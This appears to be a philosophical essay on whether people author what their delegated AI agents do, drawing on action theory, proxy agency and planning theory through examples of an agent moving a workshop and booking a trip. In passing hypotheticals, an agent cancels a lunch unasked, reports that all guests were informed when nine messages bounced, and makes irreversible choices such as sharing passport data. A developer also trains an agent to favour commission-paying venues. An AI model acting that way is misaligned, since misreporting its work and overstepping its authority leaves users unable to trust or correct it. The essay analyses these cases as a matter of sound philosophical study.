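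Aguilar also asks which intention regulates the movement, a question Bishop's account left open. If the intention that started the movement also sustains it, Bishop needs to show that intentions last in the required way. If new intentions take over during the movement, he needs to explain how they work together and respond to feedback.

### Manipulators and prostheses

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, applies these cases to the debate about free will. He argues against Derk Pereboom, who holds that people are not free or morally responsible if factors beyond their control determine what they decide. In Pereboom's first case, a team of neuroscientists presses a button just before Professor Plum deliberates about whether to murder Ms White. This makes Plum's reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her.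 Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible. He then changes the story step by step until Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and claims that none of the changes makes a relevant difference.

Buckareff replies that the manipulated Plum doesn't decide at all, because the causal path to his apparent decision runs through other people's intentions, as the path to the patient's movement did. The ordinary man's decisions also have causes, but no second agent is among them.

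This is harder to accept about Plum than about the patient. The neurophysiologist produces the movement himself, whereas Plum's neuroscientists strengthen one of his motives and then let him reason for himself. Buckareff answers that they guarantee the outcome and so leave Plum no control over it. But guaranteeing an outcome can't be enough to remove someone's control. Frankfurt's Jones couldn't have done otherwise either, because Black stood ready to take over his brain, yet Jones still killed Smith himself. Buckareff's argument therefore has to rest on what the neuroscientists actually do to Plum, and it is debatable whether strengthening a motive takes over a decision or only influences it.

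Buckareff's discussion of devices and helpers bears more directly on AI agents. He allows that if an implant reliably stood in for Plum's damaged brain tissue, decisions Plum made with its help would be his own. But a device that isn't an agent can still undermine someone's agency if its designer programmed it to intervene on the designer's behalf, in which case the designer acts by proxy. Buckareff also imagines neuroscientists who have pledged always to help Plum achieve his goals, whatever their own wishes. He considers them similar to the implant, except that they would share responsibility for Plum's decisions.

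If a general policy of matching the patient's intentions can't achieve this, as Bishop held, it isn't obvious how a pledge can. Perhaps someone who has made a pledge no longer treats each case as up to him, whereas he could drop a policy tomorrow. Buckareff generally requires that a person guide the process herself until she has carried out her intention. If powers other than her own join in, it becomes a different kind of process, much as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed attempt at one. He adds that this is particularly so when she isn't knowingly cooperating with the other agent, though Dana was cooperating knowingly.

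### Squashing cans and printing documents

An action can still belong to the person who started it, even when it passes through a long chain of machinery. Jennifer Hornsby distinguishes causing something without mediation, where the agent does all the causal work, from causing it by way of something that does part of that work. Someone who stamps on tin cans squashes them without mediation. Pulling the lever of a can-squashing machine also counts as squashing them, though the machine does part of the work. Likewise, a person can shut a door by pushing it or by pressing a button that makes it swing shut.

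In *Agency in Compound Action*, Ma (2021) discusses Hornsby's example of printing a document, which continues while the person's body is at rest. Ma concludes that printing is unmediated, even though the printer does much of the causal work. Nobody can print without a printer, and Ma argues that something is a means only if there are alternatives to it, so using a printer is not a means of printing. Ma even suggests that if English acquired a verb for squashing cans by machine, squashing them that way would become unmediated too.

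By that reasoning, a new verb for arranging things by AI agent would make Dana's errand unmediated, although the agent would still have picked the hall and dropped the lunch. Mediation in Ma's sense therefore can't settle whose choices those were. Hornsby's original distinction is more helpful, because it shows that an action can remain someone's own while something else carries out most of it. Ma also borrows the philosopher Michael Thompson's observation that we can truthfully say a woman is baking a loaf of bread while she reads the paper. In the same way, Dana could be moving the workshop while she sat in a meeting.

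Neither the can-squasher nor the oven works out what to do next. Ma thinks this kind of reasoning matters when the intermediary is a person. A secretary who follows instructions step by step has a shallower agency of her own than one who works out how to do the task.

### The cancelled lunch, step by step

On Monday Dana types out what she intends the AI agent to do. The neurophysiologist would know if his patient changed her mind, because he reads her brain. The AI agent reads Dana's message, so it would carry on if she changed her mind on the way to a meeting. Its steps depend on what she typed, and they depend on what she intends only while the message still expresses it. Aguilar's question about which intention sustains a movement has an awkward answer here, because only a piece of text sustains the errand during the meeting.

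The AI agent then discovers that the caterer doesn't deliver across the river, which is feedback on the choice of hall. It compares this with the plan, finds a conflict and sends a cancellation. It reads the caterer's confirmation, marks the item as done and goes on to step 28. Dana takes no part in the monitoring or correcting, and receives a summary that evening: hall booked, guests told, lunch cancelled.

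Whether step 27 meets Bishop's feedback condition depends on whether the AI agent has central mental processes. If it does, the feedback reaches those processes and not Dana's, and the cancellation is like the neurophysiologist's stimulation. If it doesn't, the feedback reaches nobody's central mental processes, and the AI agent is more like the reflexes that steady a hand. On Bishop's rule, the less of a mind the AI agent has, the stronger Dana's claim to have cancelled the lunch. That is plausible up to a point, but it means nobody could tell whether step 27 meets the condition just by examining the session.

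A definition that doesn't refer to minds might work better. *Discovering agents* proposes that agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions begin to affect the world differently, and describes an experiment that could in principle test for this. Dana's AI agent would probably qualify, because it would try the web form if the caterer stopped accepting cancellations by e-mail. This supports the claim that the AI agent regulates the steps, but doesn't settle whether it does so as Dana's helper or as someone else's.

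Buckareff's devices help with that. If the AI agent chose the hall across the river because it was cheap and held sixty, and Dana cares about cost, it acted much like a pledged helper. Suppose instead that its developer had trained it to favour venues that pay the developer a commission. The choice would then carry out the developer's intention, even though the hall met every condition Dana had set. In a similar case from Buckareff, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam while a neuroscientist makes sure she donates to some famine charity. Their intentions don't conflict, but Buckareff still classes the case as deviant.

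Someone might object that Dana and the AI agent should count as one system, but that would only postpone the question of authorship, because either agent might be the author of what the system does. *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* compares two devices that let people act by means of their brain signals and that differ in the source of their occasional malfunctions. It argues that whether a causal chain is deviant depends on the boundaries of the system that enables the action. Nobody needs to draw these boundaries for an ordinary arm, but they are essential for a basic action performed through a machine. If the boundary encloses both Dana and the AI agent, the feedback at step 27 never leaves the system. Aguilar similarly treats the patient and the neurophysiologist as parts of a larger system.

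The evening summary is a slow version of the feedback that Aguilar's neurophysiologist passes on. Dana would have been better informed if she had received every result as it came in, but she would have had no more part in the cancellation unless her response could change what happened next. A summary can also mislead, like the mirrors. Suppose the AI agent reports that all fifty-eight guests know about the new hall, but it has only counted the messages it sent, and nine of them bounced. If a colleague happens to mention the move to those nine guests, everyone arrives at the right place as Dana intended, but those nine do so by luck.

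So the AI agent regulates the individual steps, and Dana regulates the errand on a slower timescale, because she can read the summary, see that there is no lunch and order sandwiches. Control is often nested in this way. When a person pours tea, she controls the pouring while her reflexes adjust her grip, and no one thinks that her reflexes are pouring the tea. There is a stronger case for saying that the AI agent is doing the errand, because its adjustments include choices that Dana might have wanted to weigh up herself.

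### What an approval gate restores

At step 22 Dana is in the loop, because the deposit waits for her answer. She has a stronger kind of control over this one payment than the coasting driver has over his car, which keeps rolling whether or not he is paying attention.

But a gate checks the session only at certain points. Sixteen steps passed between Dana's two approvals, and the AI agent did not bring her the corrections it needed and made in that time, such as cancelling the lunch. A user can judge every approval correctly and still miss a problem that arises between them. A gate also shows only part of each decision. The deposit prompt let Dana catch a wrong amount, but it did not show her that the agent had neglected the lecture theatre.

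Adding gates would help with the timing, but it is less clear whether it would make the steps Dana's own. If the neurophysiologist asked the patient, "Shall I raise your arm now?" before every movement and waited for her answer, her arm would never move without her consent, but we would still naturally say that he raises it with her permission. To regulate the movement, she would have to be able to say "higher" or "the other one". A gate that accepts only yes or no leaves the AI agent to work out the correction. A gate that showed Dana the lecture theatre beside the hall and let her reply "the one near the station, and keep the lunch" would come much closer to restoring the loop.

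The comparison with the arm fails for the deposit, however, because Dana makes the payment herself by pressing yes, while the patient who says yes only lets someone else raise her arm.

### Moving an arm and moving a workshop

Peacocke, Bishop and Aguilar were all concerned with basic actions, and moving a workshop is not one. Dana moved it by typing, and her only basic actions in the session were bodily movements, such as moving her fingers. No second agent interfered with these. If step 27 fails Bishop's conditions, that shows only that cancelling the lunch was not a basic action of Dana's, which was already clear.

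Aguilar separates his cases from what H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré called interpersonal interactions. When one person gets another to do something, the causal chain starts with the first person's basic action and ends with the second's. But the patient and the neurophysiologist both contribute to a single movement of one body. Delegating an errand to an AI agent is much closer to an interpersonal interaction, if the agent acts at all.

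The difference between passing on a decision and making one still applies to errands. When the AI agent updated the calendar at step 40, it copied details from an announcement that Dana had just read and approved, so it did roughly what the assistant does with the wires. When it cancelled the lunch, it chose what to send, as the neurophysiologist does. But the neurophysiologist's intervention is troubling partly because people normally move their own arms, whereas they aren't expected to deal with caterers themselves. People often cancel lunches through others and truthfully say "I cancelled it". Whether Dana can say so depends partly on what she had authorized the AI agent to do in her name, and facts about feedback don't determine that.

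## Acting through a spokesperson or an estate agent

A proxy is someone whose authorised acts count as the principal's own. In March 2017, after Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, denied that Obama or any official in his White House had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Obama had no control over Lewis's mouth, yet a journalist could correctly report that Obama had made the denial. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *Proxy Assertion* that this is possible because of what people have agreed to accept, and that it depends hardly at all on control.

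### How a spokesperson's words become an announcement

Getting someone else to do something doesn't always amount to doing it. As Ludwig points out in *Proxy Agency* (2017), you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. Announcing something is different because the activity is partly made up of rules, which philosophers call constitutive. Chess is the standard example, since two people who aren't intentionally following its rules aren't playing chess, whatever they do with the pieces. Rules of procedure for meetings, by contrast, only regulate something that would go on without them. Someone who follows a constitutive rule doesn't just cause a result, because her move is part of the game, much as each person in a ring around a house is part of what surrounds it.

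Chess players can use a bottle top as a king if they both treat it as one. The bottle top then has a status function, which is a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. A $20 bill also has a status function, whereas a gun can fire regardless of what people think of it. A status role is a status function held by an agent, who must exercise her own agency to perform it. Judges, senators and spokespeople all have status roles.

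Suppose a union appoints a spokeswoman and gives her a statement to read to journalists. The journalists know her role and can tell when she is speaking in it. When she reads the statement aloud, her words count as the union's announcement, because everyone involved already accepts that one person can speak for others in this way. The union is now committed to what she read. She is the agent of the utterance, but the union makes the announcement, and she only takes the last step in it.

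English sometimes has separate verbs for what the proxy does and what the principal does. A lawyer files the papers and her client files for bankruptcy; the Senate ratifies a treaty and the United States enters into it. Sometimes one verb covers both. "The AI agent cancelled the lunch" and "Dana cancelled the lunch" could both be true, even though they can seem to credit different people with the same act, if the first describes sending an e-mail and the second describes ending an order. But usage is an unreliable guide to whether someone is acting through a proxy. Ludwig, for example, considers police officers the public's proxies, but nobody says that the public arrested a burglar.

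### Speaking for someone who isn't listening

The union's announcement would still be its members' own even if they were all asleep when their spokeswoman read it. Bishop's feedback condition concerned actions such as raising an arm, which no agreement can bring about. If everyone in the hospital agreed to count the neurophysiologist's stimulation as the patient's raising her arm, she still wouldn't be raising it. But a lunch order exists only because a customer and a caterer accept certain acts as placing or ending it, and they can also accept somebody else's act as ending it on the customer's behalf.

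The theory of proxies helps with only some of Dana's thirty-eight steps. Cancelling the old room, cancelling the lunch and agreeing to half past ten all change what she and somebody else owe each other, but reading a dozen venues' web pages does not. The theory therefore doesn't explain whether the sixteen look-ups are hers. If they are, it is because she used a tool to make them.

A spokesperson with a fixed text also has no choices to make, unlike Dana's AI agent. Ludwig's example of a proxy with more freedom is someone to whom an investor grants a power of attorney to manage his investments as she thinks best. He counts as buying and selling the shares she picks, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares, even though he is intentionally handling his investments through her. Similarly, Dana could have cancelled the lunch through the AI agent without intending to, or even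 knowing about it. Davidson's man who alerts a burglar by switching on a light also acts unintentionally, but the investor's case has a principled limit. The trades he authorised count as his actions, but not everything that follows from hiring her does.

Spokespeople who answer questions in their own words raise a finer problem. In a 2015 television interview, Marie Harf of the US State Department said she thought there were a few stages to defeating Islamic State, the first being to remove its leaders and fighters from the battlefield in Iraq. Ludwig would accept a report that the Obama administration claimed to have a multistage plan, but not that it claimed anything about what Harf thought. The administration is committed to the gist, while the details are Harf's. A principal may disavow any detail that his own intention left open, along with anything beyond the spokesperson's authority.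 If he knows what she said and lets it stand, people will often take him to have endorsed it, though that doesn't mean he intended it all along. (Agency law has its own rules about approval after the fact.)

A government can disown a spokesperson's clumsy phrase with little harm to listeners, but the speaker who asked Dana for a later start may have changed his train. Ludwig notes that a principal can also give a proxy the power to commit him to things he never specifically intended. Whether Dana may disown the half past ten start therefore depends on whether the AI agent had the power to settle times or only to pass on the times she chose.

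Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, explains the principal's commitment in terms of responsibility. In her view, a union speaks through its negotiator because, by authorising the negotiator, it took responsibility in advance for whatever she would agree to within her limits. The common view that the speaker is whoever has the intention to communicate doesn't explain how the union can accept an offer it hasn't seen, since the intention to accept that particular deal is the negotiator's. A defender of the common view might say that the union had a conditional intention to accept any deal that met its demands. Paterson replies that someone can have a conditional intention and still not act on it when the condition is met. For example, someone can intend to take an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain, then see the forecast and leave the umbrella at home.

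This responsibility means owing whatever was promised, not being to blame, and it can fall on people who never volunteered for it. Paterson calls a party that takes it on willingly a major speaker, and one that merely ends up with it a minor speaker. If an unpopular king has the legal authority to declare war, his declaration may bind a nation that never chose him, and its citizens can work to reverse it without contradicting themselves. Dana could be in a similar position at step 33 if the software's default settings let it answer speakers and she didn't know. She would owe the speaker his later start and have good reason to try to get out of it.

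Paterson adds a condition in a later paper. According to Altner and Rachar's *Introduction* (2024) to the journal issue in which it appeared, she holds that principals are as responsible as if they had acted themselves when the proxy has their authorisation and acts coherently from their perspective. *Proxies as extending agents*, the abstract of a talk, is about the related question of what a proxy must do so that the principal doesn't become alienated from the act. From Dana's perspective, it is coherent to cancel a lunch that couldn't reach the hall, but probably not to leave fifty-eight guests unfed and mention it only in an evening summary, and step 27 began both.

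### The estate agent and the limits of her power

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, analyses the sale of a house through an estate agent as one action consisting of two events, the owner authorising the agent and the agent carrying out the sale. Both people contribute intentionally, but only the owner is the author of the action, and only under certain conditions.

The homeowner must be able to sell the house himself, because nobody can authorise the sale of a house they don't own. He must transfer that ability to the estate agent. Permission isn't enough, because it only removes a prohibition. She must accept the role, because nobody can impose it on her, and she must stay within the limits of the power he has granted. If she does, the sale is his act, but anything she does beyond those limits is her own act, even if she meant to do it in his name.

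An act can fall within the limits under one description and outside them under another. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy without specifying the words, and she uses derogatory language. For Garcia-Godinez, the company announced the policy but may not be the author of the derogatory version. The limits can also change without the spokesperson knowing. In another of his examples, a company lets a spokesperson talk about a new product and later forbids her to mention prices, but she hasn't heard about the change and reveals them. He thinks the company could argue that it isn't liable, which seems hard on anyone who relied on her. The same problem could arise for Dana, because if she changed her mind during a meeting, the AI agent wouldn't be informed either.

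Garcia-Godinez distinguishes proxies from delegates. In his terms, someone in a chain of command assigns a delegate a task or forces it on him, but doesn't give him the power to act as the principal. A mafia boss can delegate a killing to a hitman but can't authorise it, because the boss has no right to kill that he could transfer. Dana delegated her errand in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't settle whether she also made the AI agent her proxy.

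He also doesn't count an employee as a proxy just for being an employee. If her negligence injures someone, her employer may have to pay because he is responsible for the consequences of her work, but the conduct is hers. Spokespeople are often employees too, so the distinction must apply to acts, not people. A spokeswoman is a proxy when she announces a policy and an ordinary employee when she backs the company car into a gate. Similarly, Dana's AI agent could be acting as a proxy when it agrees to half past ten, but not if it crashed a venue's website by loading pages too fast.

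On this account, a person can be to blame without having to compensate anyone. If the owner and the estate agent both knew the house was defective, both are to blame, because the sale needed both of them. But the duty to compensate depends on who the author is. If the estate agent acted within her power, the owner is the author and must compensate the buyer. If she exceeded it, she is the author and must normally compensate the owner, although the owner may also be liable for failing to supervise her.

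### Can software accept a role?

An estate agent can turn a client down. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites a legal definition of agency that requires both the principal and the agent to consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under her control. It observes that software, unlike a human agent, does not give this consent. If that is right, Dana's AI agent isn't a proxy, however well it does the job.

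Current AI agents may qualify as agents. On a functionalist view of the mind, which identifies mental states by what they do, agency requires little. Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably qualifies, because it represents the state of the board, aims to win and selects moves accordingly. But accepting a role takes more than having goals. Garcia-Godinez thinks that a proxy takes on an obligation by accepting, and so may have to answer for wrongdoing and pay for damage. An AI agent may reply that it will take care of the workshop, and may decline other requests, which looks a little like accepting, but it has no money of its own to pay for damage.

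Alternatively, holding a status role may not require accepting it. Ludwig himself recognises that people hold some status roles, such as prisoner of war, without accepting them. The captors enforce the rules and plan for when a prisoner doesn't cooperate, rather than relying on his agreement. Some things have status functions without being agents at all, such as a royal seal, which can commit a king. If Dana and the caterer both accept that a message from her account ends the order, it is hard to see why ending it should also require the sender's consent.

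Unlike a seal, a human proxy makes decisions, and the proxy's acceptance of the role seems to have two purposes. It gives the proxy a reason to respect the limits of their power, and it makes them answerable if they don't. For an AI agent, training and technical restrictions might achieve the first without any acceptance, at least if they work reliably. Here an AI agent differs most from a dog, which Garcia-Godinez says nobody can authorise to do anything. A dog can't understand the limits of a power of attorney, whereas an AI agent can represent a rule such as "no deposits over $300" and follow it when planning. But nothing comparable makes an AI agent answerable. So it could plausibly act as a proxy as long as it stays within its limits, in which case Dana is the author of what it does and owes whatever is owed. When it exceeds them, the agent itself is the author and debtor under the theory,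 though it can't be either in any useful sense. A claim by somebody like the caterer then has to fall on a person for some other reason, such as poor supervision.

Promises raise the same problem. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, criticises the popular idea that chatbots speak as proxies for the companies that own them. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, and users who receive a promise from a chatbot treat the chatbot as the one obliged to keep it. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we have to widen our notion of responsibility. Step 33 is an easier case because the speaker wrote to Dana and received an answer from her account, so he has somebody to hold to half past ten.

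But he may not know that software wrote the answer. In Ludwig's simplest case, the mechanism works only if the audience recognises that the spokesperson is acting in her role. A speaker who thinks Dana wrote to him personally doesn't recognise any proxy. He may still accept that whatever comes from her account is hers, as people do with letters a secretary has drafted, so the message would probably bind her anyway, though more like a seal would than a spokesperson.

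### Using an agent as an instrument

Dana might not need a proxy if the AI agent is just an instrument. Köhler rejects the usual objection to this view, that instruments don't make choices, in a reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Nyholm had argued that people and the AI systems they supervise act together, like an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the robbing, but the adult started the robbery, can step in, and is responsible for it.

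Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that supervision makes the parties collaborators. On Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each party must intend that *they* do the thing, they must intend to do it through plans that fit together, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. A self-driving car can do its job without any of that. The car intends to reach an address, and the passenger intends to use the car to get home. Dana's errand seems similar, since it would have gone just as well if the AI agent had no notion of doing something together with Dana.

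According to Köhler, people use AI systems as instruments, and an instrument can be an agent. People use horses to travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to control pests. A police dog is an agent, but its trainer must still train it properly and its handler must still keep it away from bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine that works partly by chance if each carries a five per cent risk of hurting somebody.

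Köhler argues that it can be fair to hold users responsible for what they couldn't predict, because they chose to use something unpredictable. This is harmless with a chess engine, because no move can hurt anyone, but sending out an armed robot when you can't predict what it will do is reckless. Even when a system is reliable and everyone has taken due care, a small risk remains, and any resulting harm may be an accident for which nobody is to blame.

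As Köhler says, all of this concerns moral responsibility for harm, so it doesn't settle who authored an action. A handler can be fully responsible for a bite even though the animal did the biting. If a horse picks its own way round a fallen tree, the rider has still ridden home, but it would be odd to say that she chose to pass the tree on the left. So an agent that someone uses as an instrument, in Köhler's sense, can still be partly the author of what happens, while a hammer can't. The claim that Dana did all thirty-eight steps requires the AI agent to be like the hammer, but its choice of hall suggests that it is more like the horse.

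Proposals about AI agents sometimes combine the two pictures. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes a user who transfers her authority to an AI agent and exercises her own autonomy through it, as she would through a proxy. It also argues that websites should let people use an AI agent just as they let people use any browser, which treats the AI agent as an instrument. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether a website may turn the AI agent away, because the visit is the user's on either picture. It matters more for the lunch, because browsers don't make decisions such as whether to cancel it.

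### The lunch nobody mentioned

The views give different answers about step 27, a choice that Dana never considered.

| What the AI agent is | Did Dana cancel the lunch? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy, on Garcia-Godinez's account | Yes, if her grant of power covered it; if not, the AI agent is the author | The limits of the grant |
| A proxy with some freedom, on Ludwig's account | Yes, though not intentionally, if her grant covered it | The limits of the grant, and how specific her intention was |
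| An instrument like a hammer | Yes, though not intentionally | Whether her instruction caused it |
| An agent that she uses, as in Köhler's examples | Left open; she may be to blame for it | The risks she took and the care she showed |
| Something like an employee | No, but she or her employer may have to pay | The relationship between them |

The hammer view gives the simplest answer but the least believable one. If the AI agent had misread the calendar and cancelled a wedding, that cancellation would be Dana's for exactly the same reason as the cancelled lunch is. The proxy views can separate these cases. Moving an event ordinarily involves cancelling whatever can't move with it, so the instruction to move the workshop arguably covered cancelling the lunch, but clearly not a wedding.

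But Dana never set the limits. She typed one sentence, and someone has to decide afterwards what it included. With estate agents, custom settles many such questions, because buyers, sellers and courts have had a long time to work out what an instruction to sell includes. We have much less custom to tell us what people mean when they ask software to move a workshop. Until more develops, we can use a proxy theory to identify what the authorship of step 27 depends on, but often we won't be able to determine who the author was.

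### A mandate that nobody revokes

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a 2026 proposal, classifies an AI agent by whether someone holds a mandate over it, rather than by what kind of agent the software is. A mandate authorises the agent to do specified things on that person's behalf, and the person can revoke it. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it and autonomous if nobody does, regardless of where its goals came from or who owns it. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous even if engineers gave it the aim of winning, while a coding agent that finishes a task for a developer is delegated, however little the developer watches.

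This is a different sense of "autonomous" from the one in the five levels of autonomy, where a user who only observes has the most autonomous kind of agent. Dana could read nothing but the evening log and still have a delegated agent. The proposal also separates the mandate from the power to switch the software off. If a vendor runs the AI agent while Dana holds the mandate, revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for her, whereas shutting the agent down ends its operation. Suppose Dana withdraws her permission after step 26, but the vendor's server keeps running the agent and it cancels the lunch. It sends the caterer the same e-mail, for the same reason, as it would have with her permission, but it no longer has any authority from her. The definition depends on a person's standing towards the software, so nobody could apply it just by watching what the software does.

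The investor's power of attorney suggests that it is enough for Dana to be able to revoke the mandate, even if she never does. He might leave it in place for ten years without thinking about it, and the trades would still be his. Revocation doesn't have to be quick, either, because he only needs to be able to end the arrangement, not correct individual steps. The coasting driver, by contrast, needs to be able to turn the wheel before the car leaves the road.

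But the investor knows that he has an arrangement, whereas someone else might forget theirs. Suppose that two years ago Dana told an AI agent to book a room for the first Monday of every month. The meetings have stopped and she has forgotten the agent, but it is still booking rooms. It still meets the definition of a delegated agent, because she can revoke its mandate at any time. Yet we can't infer what she wants from her failure to revoke it, just as we couldn't infer her wishes about lunch from her silence at step 27. The bookings may well bind her, since the venue can't know that she forgot. They are hers in roughly the sense that the king's war is the nation's, although she did once ask for them.

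*Delegation Rights* would base delegation on continuing authorisation, which requires more than a theoretical power to revoke. The user should know which software she has authorised, what data it can see, which actions it may take and for how long. She should also be able to end its authority without closing the account, and have a log of what it did and under what authorisation. Without effective revocation, the paper argues, the arrangement would begin to resemble handing over the account. Ludwig requires less knowledge from someone who joins an organisation. A new member can accept the whole structure, including powers she has never heard of, much as people accept contracts without reading the small print. That may be enough to bind her, but it is a weak reason to call every resulting act her own.

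Even if Dana remembers a mandate and approves of it, that doesn't show that a particular act falls within it. The doubt is greatest with AI agents that run indefinitely and choose their own next task. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that when such an agent uses a person's password or other credential, this isn't enough evidence that the person authorised what it did. The paper recommends a record that links each effect back through the tool and the AI agent to the part of the delegation that covered it. Such a record would show the forgotten room bookings as authorised, because Dana did ask for a room every month. An expiry date would have helped more, because the AI agent would have had to stop and ask her whether she still wanted the rooms.

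## Giving an agent a goal and leaving it the means

When Dana asked for a room on the first Monday of every month, she left almost nothing to decide. People more often give an AI agent an outcome and a limit. Suppose Jonas lives in Vienna and is going to a conference in Edinburgh that runs from Wednesday to Friday. He types, "Book me a trip to the conference for under 900 euros."

### What Jonas left open

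The AI agent books flights out on Tuesday evening and back on Friday evening for €280, and three nights in a hotel at €95 each. The total is €565 (the prices are invented), so the trip meets Jonas's instruction, but other trips would have met it too.

| Choice | What the AI agent picked | What else fitted the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | 23A | Any other seat |
| Airline | The cheapest direct flight | Another airline for €30 more |
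| Dates | Home on Friday evening | Home on Saturday, with a fourth night |
| Refundability | No refund if he cancels | The same flight, refundable, for €350 |
| Passport data | A reseller that keeps his passport number | The airline's own site, at the same price |

Jonas doesn't care where he sits or which airline he flies with, but a colleague who collects air miles would care about the airline. Nobody can sort this list without knowing whose trip it is. A reasonable test is whether Jonas would want to make the choice himself once he saw the alternative.

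He would want to make the one about the refund. His father is waiting for a date for an operation and may need him that week. The refundable fare costs €70 more, but Jonas gets all of it back if he cancels. If *p* is the chance that he cancels, the two fares cost the same on average when

$$280 = 350(1 - p)$$

so *p* = 0.2. Jonas would put his own chance at about one in three, which makes the refundable fare about €47 cheaper for him on average. The AI agent didn't know about the operation.

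The booking is correct, but Jonas can't take the passport number back from the reseller, and that problem isn't financial. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this kind of dissatisfaction "delegation regret", where the output is fine but the agent has gone beyond what the user meant to authorise. Among the students in the study, trust seemed to depend on whether an action was irreversible and visible to outsiders, as well as on the stakes.

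Researchers who test AI agents on travel often treat such gaps as hidden preferences. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark that includes travel booking, the user's first message leaves out preferences such as a favourite airline. Exactly one option satisfies all the user's preferences, and the agent has to find it by asking. This describes the refund well, but not the return date. Jonas hasn't decided whether to stay until Saturday, because that depends on who else is going, so the agent couldn't have got a return date by asking him on Monday. As one participant in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) put it, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". That study found that human travel agents put off some decisions to keep a plan flexible, while AI tools produced overly fixed itineraries.

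### Filling in someone else's plan

Michael Bratman's planning theory explains why a plan can be unfinished without being defective. Bratman (1987) treats intentions, unlike desires, as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he points out that he could reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even knowing he can't do both. But intending both would be irrational, because intentions are meant to coordinate what a person does over time.

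Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, applied the theory to the design of artificial agents. In their example, someone decides to buy a book and leaves for later which route to take to the shop and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Thinking takes time and the world may change, so it often isn't worth settling such details early. But plans have to meet two demands:

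- **Consistency.** It must be possible to carry out all of a person's plans together if her beliefs are true. A plan to spend all her cash on lunch is consistent with a plan to buy a book, but not with a plan to pay for the book in cash.
- **Means-end coherence.** She must fill in the plan with enough detail, in time for it to work.

Jonas intends to go to the conference, so coherence requires him to arrange a way of getting there. He does this by delegating the task to the AI agent. His own plan then needs no more detail until he packs, and the agent has to work out the remaining details.

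There seems to be no general reason why someone else's additions can't belong to his plan. If his wife had booked the flight knowing everything he knows, we would naturally say he was planning to fly out on Tuesday. The flight would serve the goal he had set and fit with everything else he meant to do.

An AI agent can check for that fit only against the plans it knows about. The 1988 design includes a filter that discards options incompatible with existing plans, and Bratman and colleagues accept that it may be "leaky", letting through options that clash, or "clogged", blocking options that don't. Jonas's calendar makes his agent's filter both leaky and clogged. He had promised to go to his daughter's recital on Tuesday evening but never wrote it down, so the filter let the Tuesday flight through. It blocked an early Wednesday flight that would have suited him, because he had cancelled a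 breakfast meeting without deleting it from the calendar. The agent's booking serves his goal but makes him miss the recital he had also planned to attend, so it is hard to describe the booking as simply the next part of what he intended.

Bratman argues that people can do things intentionally without intending exactly those things. If he is right, Jonas could have booked the Tuesday flight intentionally even though he never intended to book that flight in particular. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He hits one through skill, and surely he hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit it, he would also have needed an intention to hit the other, since he was trying equally hard at both, and the two intentions would be inconsistent. But playing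 both games was sensible, so he must have hit the target intentionally without intending to hit it.

This gives limited support for crediting Jonas with the details. The player watches the target and steers towards it himself, whereas Jonas did no steering. His case is closer to that of Ludwig's investor, who buys shares through someone else but doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares.

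### When the agent's own standards decide

The demands on plans rule out some options but usually leave several. In the 1988 design, the agent then deliberates between them based on her own beliefs and desires. An AI agent that deliberates for Jonas has his budget but not his distal reasons, meaning the wider plans and values behind the trip, so it needs some other basis for choosing.

One way to find out what does is to offer a model many choices and work out what it values. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told language models that a user relied on them for every decision, then gave them 240 pairs of hotel rooms. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, minibar, whether the user could cancel for a refund, and a few other respects. The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each feature adds to or subtracts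 from a room's appeal and the more appealing room is more likely to win. The weights imply a willingness to pay, for example

$$\text{value of a refund} = -\frac{\beta_{\text{refund}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

where each β is the change in appeal per unit of the feature, and the one for price is negative. If a refund adds as much appeal as HK$300 off the price, the model is in effect willing to pay HK$300 of the user's money for it.

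The larger models generally valued the features more highly than guests did in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. Describing the user as a business traveller raised the models' values, and describing the user as a student lowered them. Reusens and colleagues don't treat the guests' values as correct, and a rich traveller might be happy with the models' choices. Some smaller models consistently picked whichever room came first, without weighing the features.

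Shopping agents have similar tendencies. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected what they bought, and that this effect differed between models. The models also gave widely different weight to price and ratings. So two people with the same wishes could type the same sentence and get different hotels because their software ran on different models.

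If Jonas would be equally happy with either of two hotels, it doesn't matter that the AI agent took the first on the list, since he might have done the same. It matters more if the agent spends an extra €200 on a view he wouldn't have paid for. The trip is still his, and the agent has filled in his plan, but it chose to pay for the view because of the model's training, not because of anything he wants.

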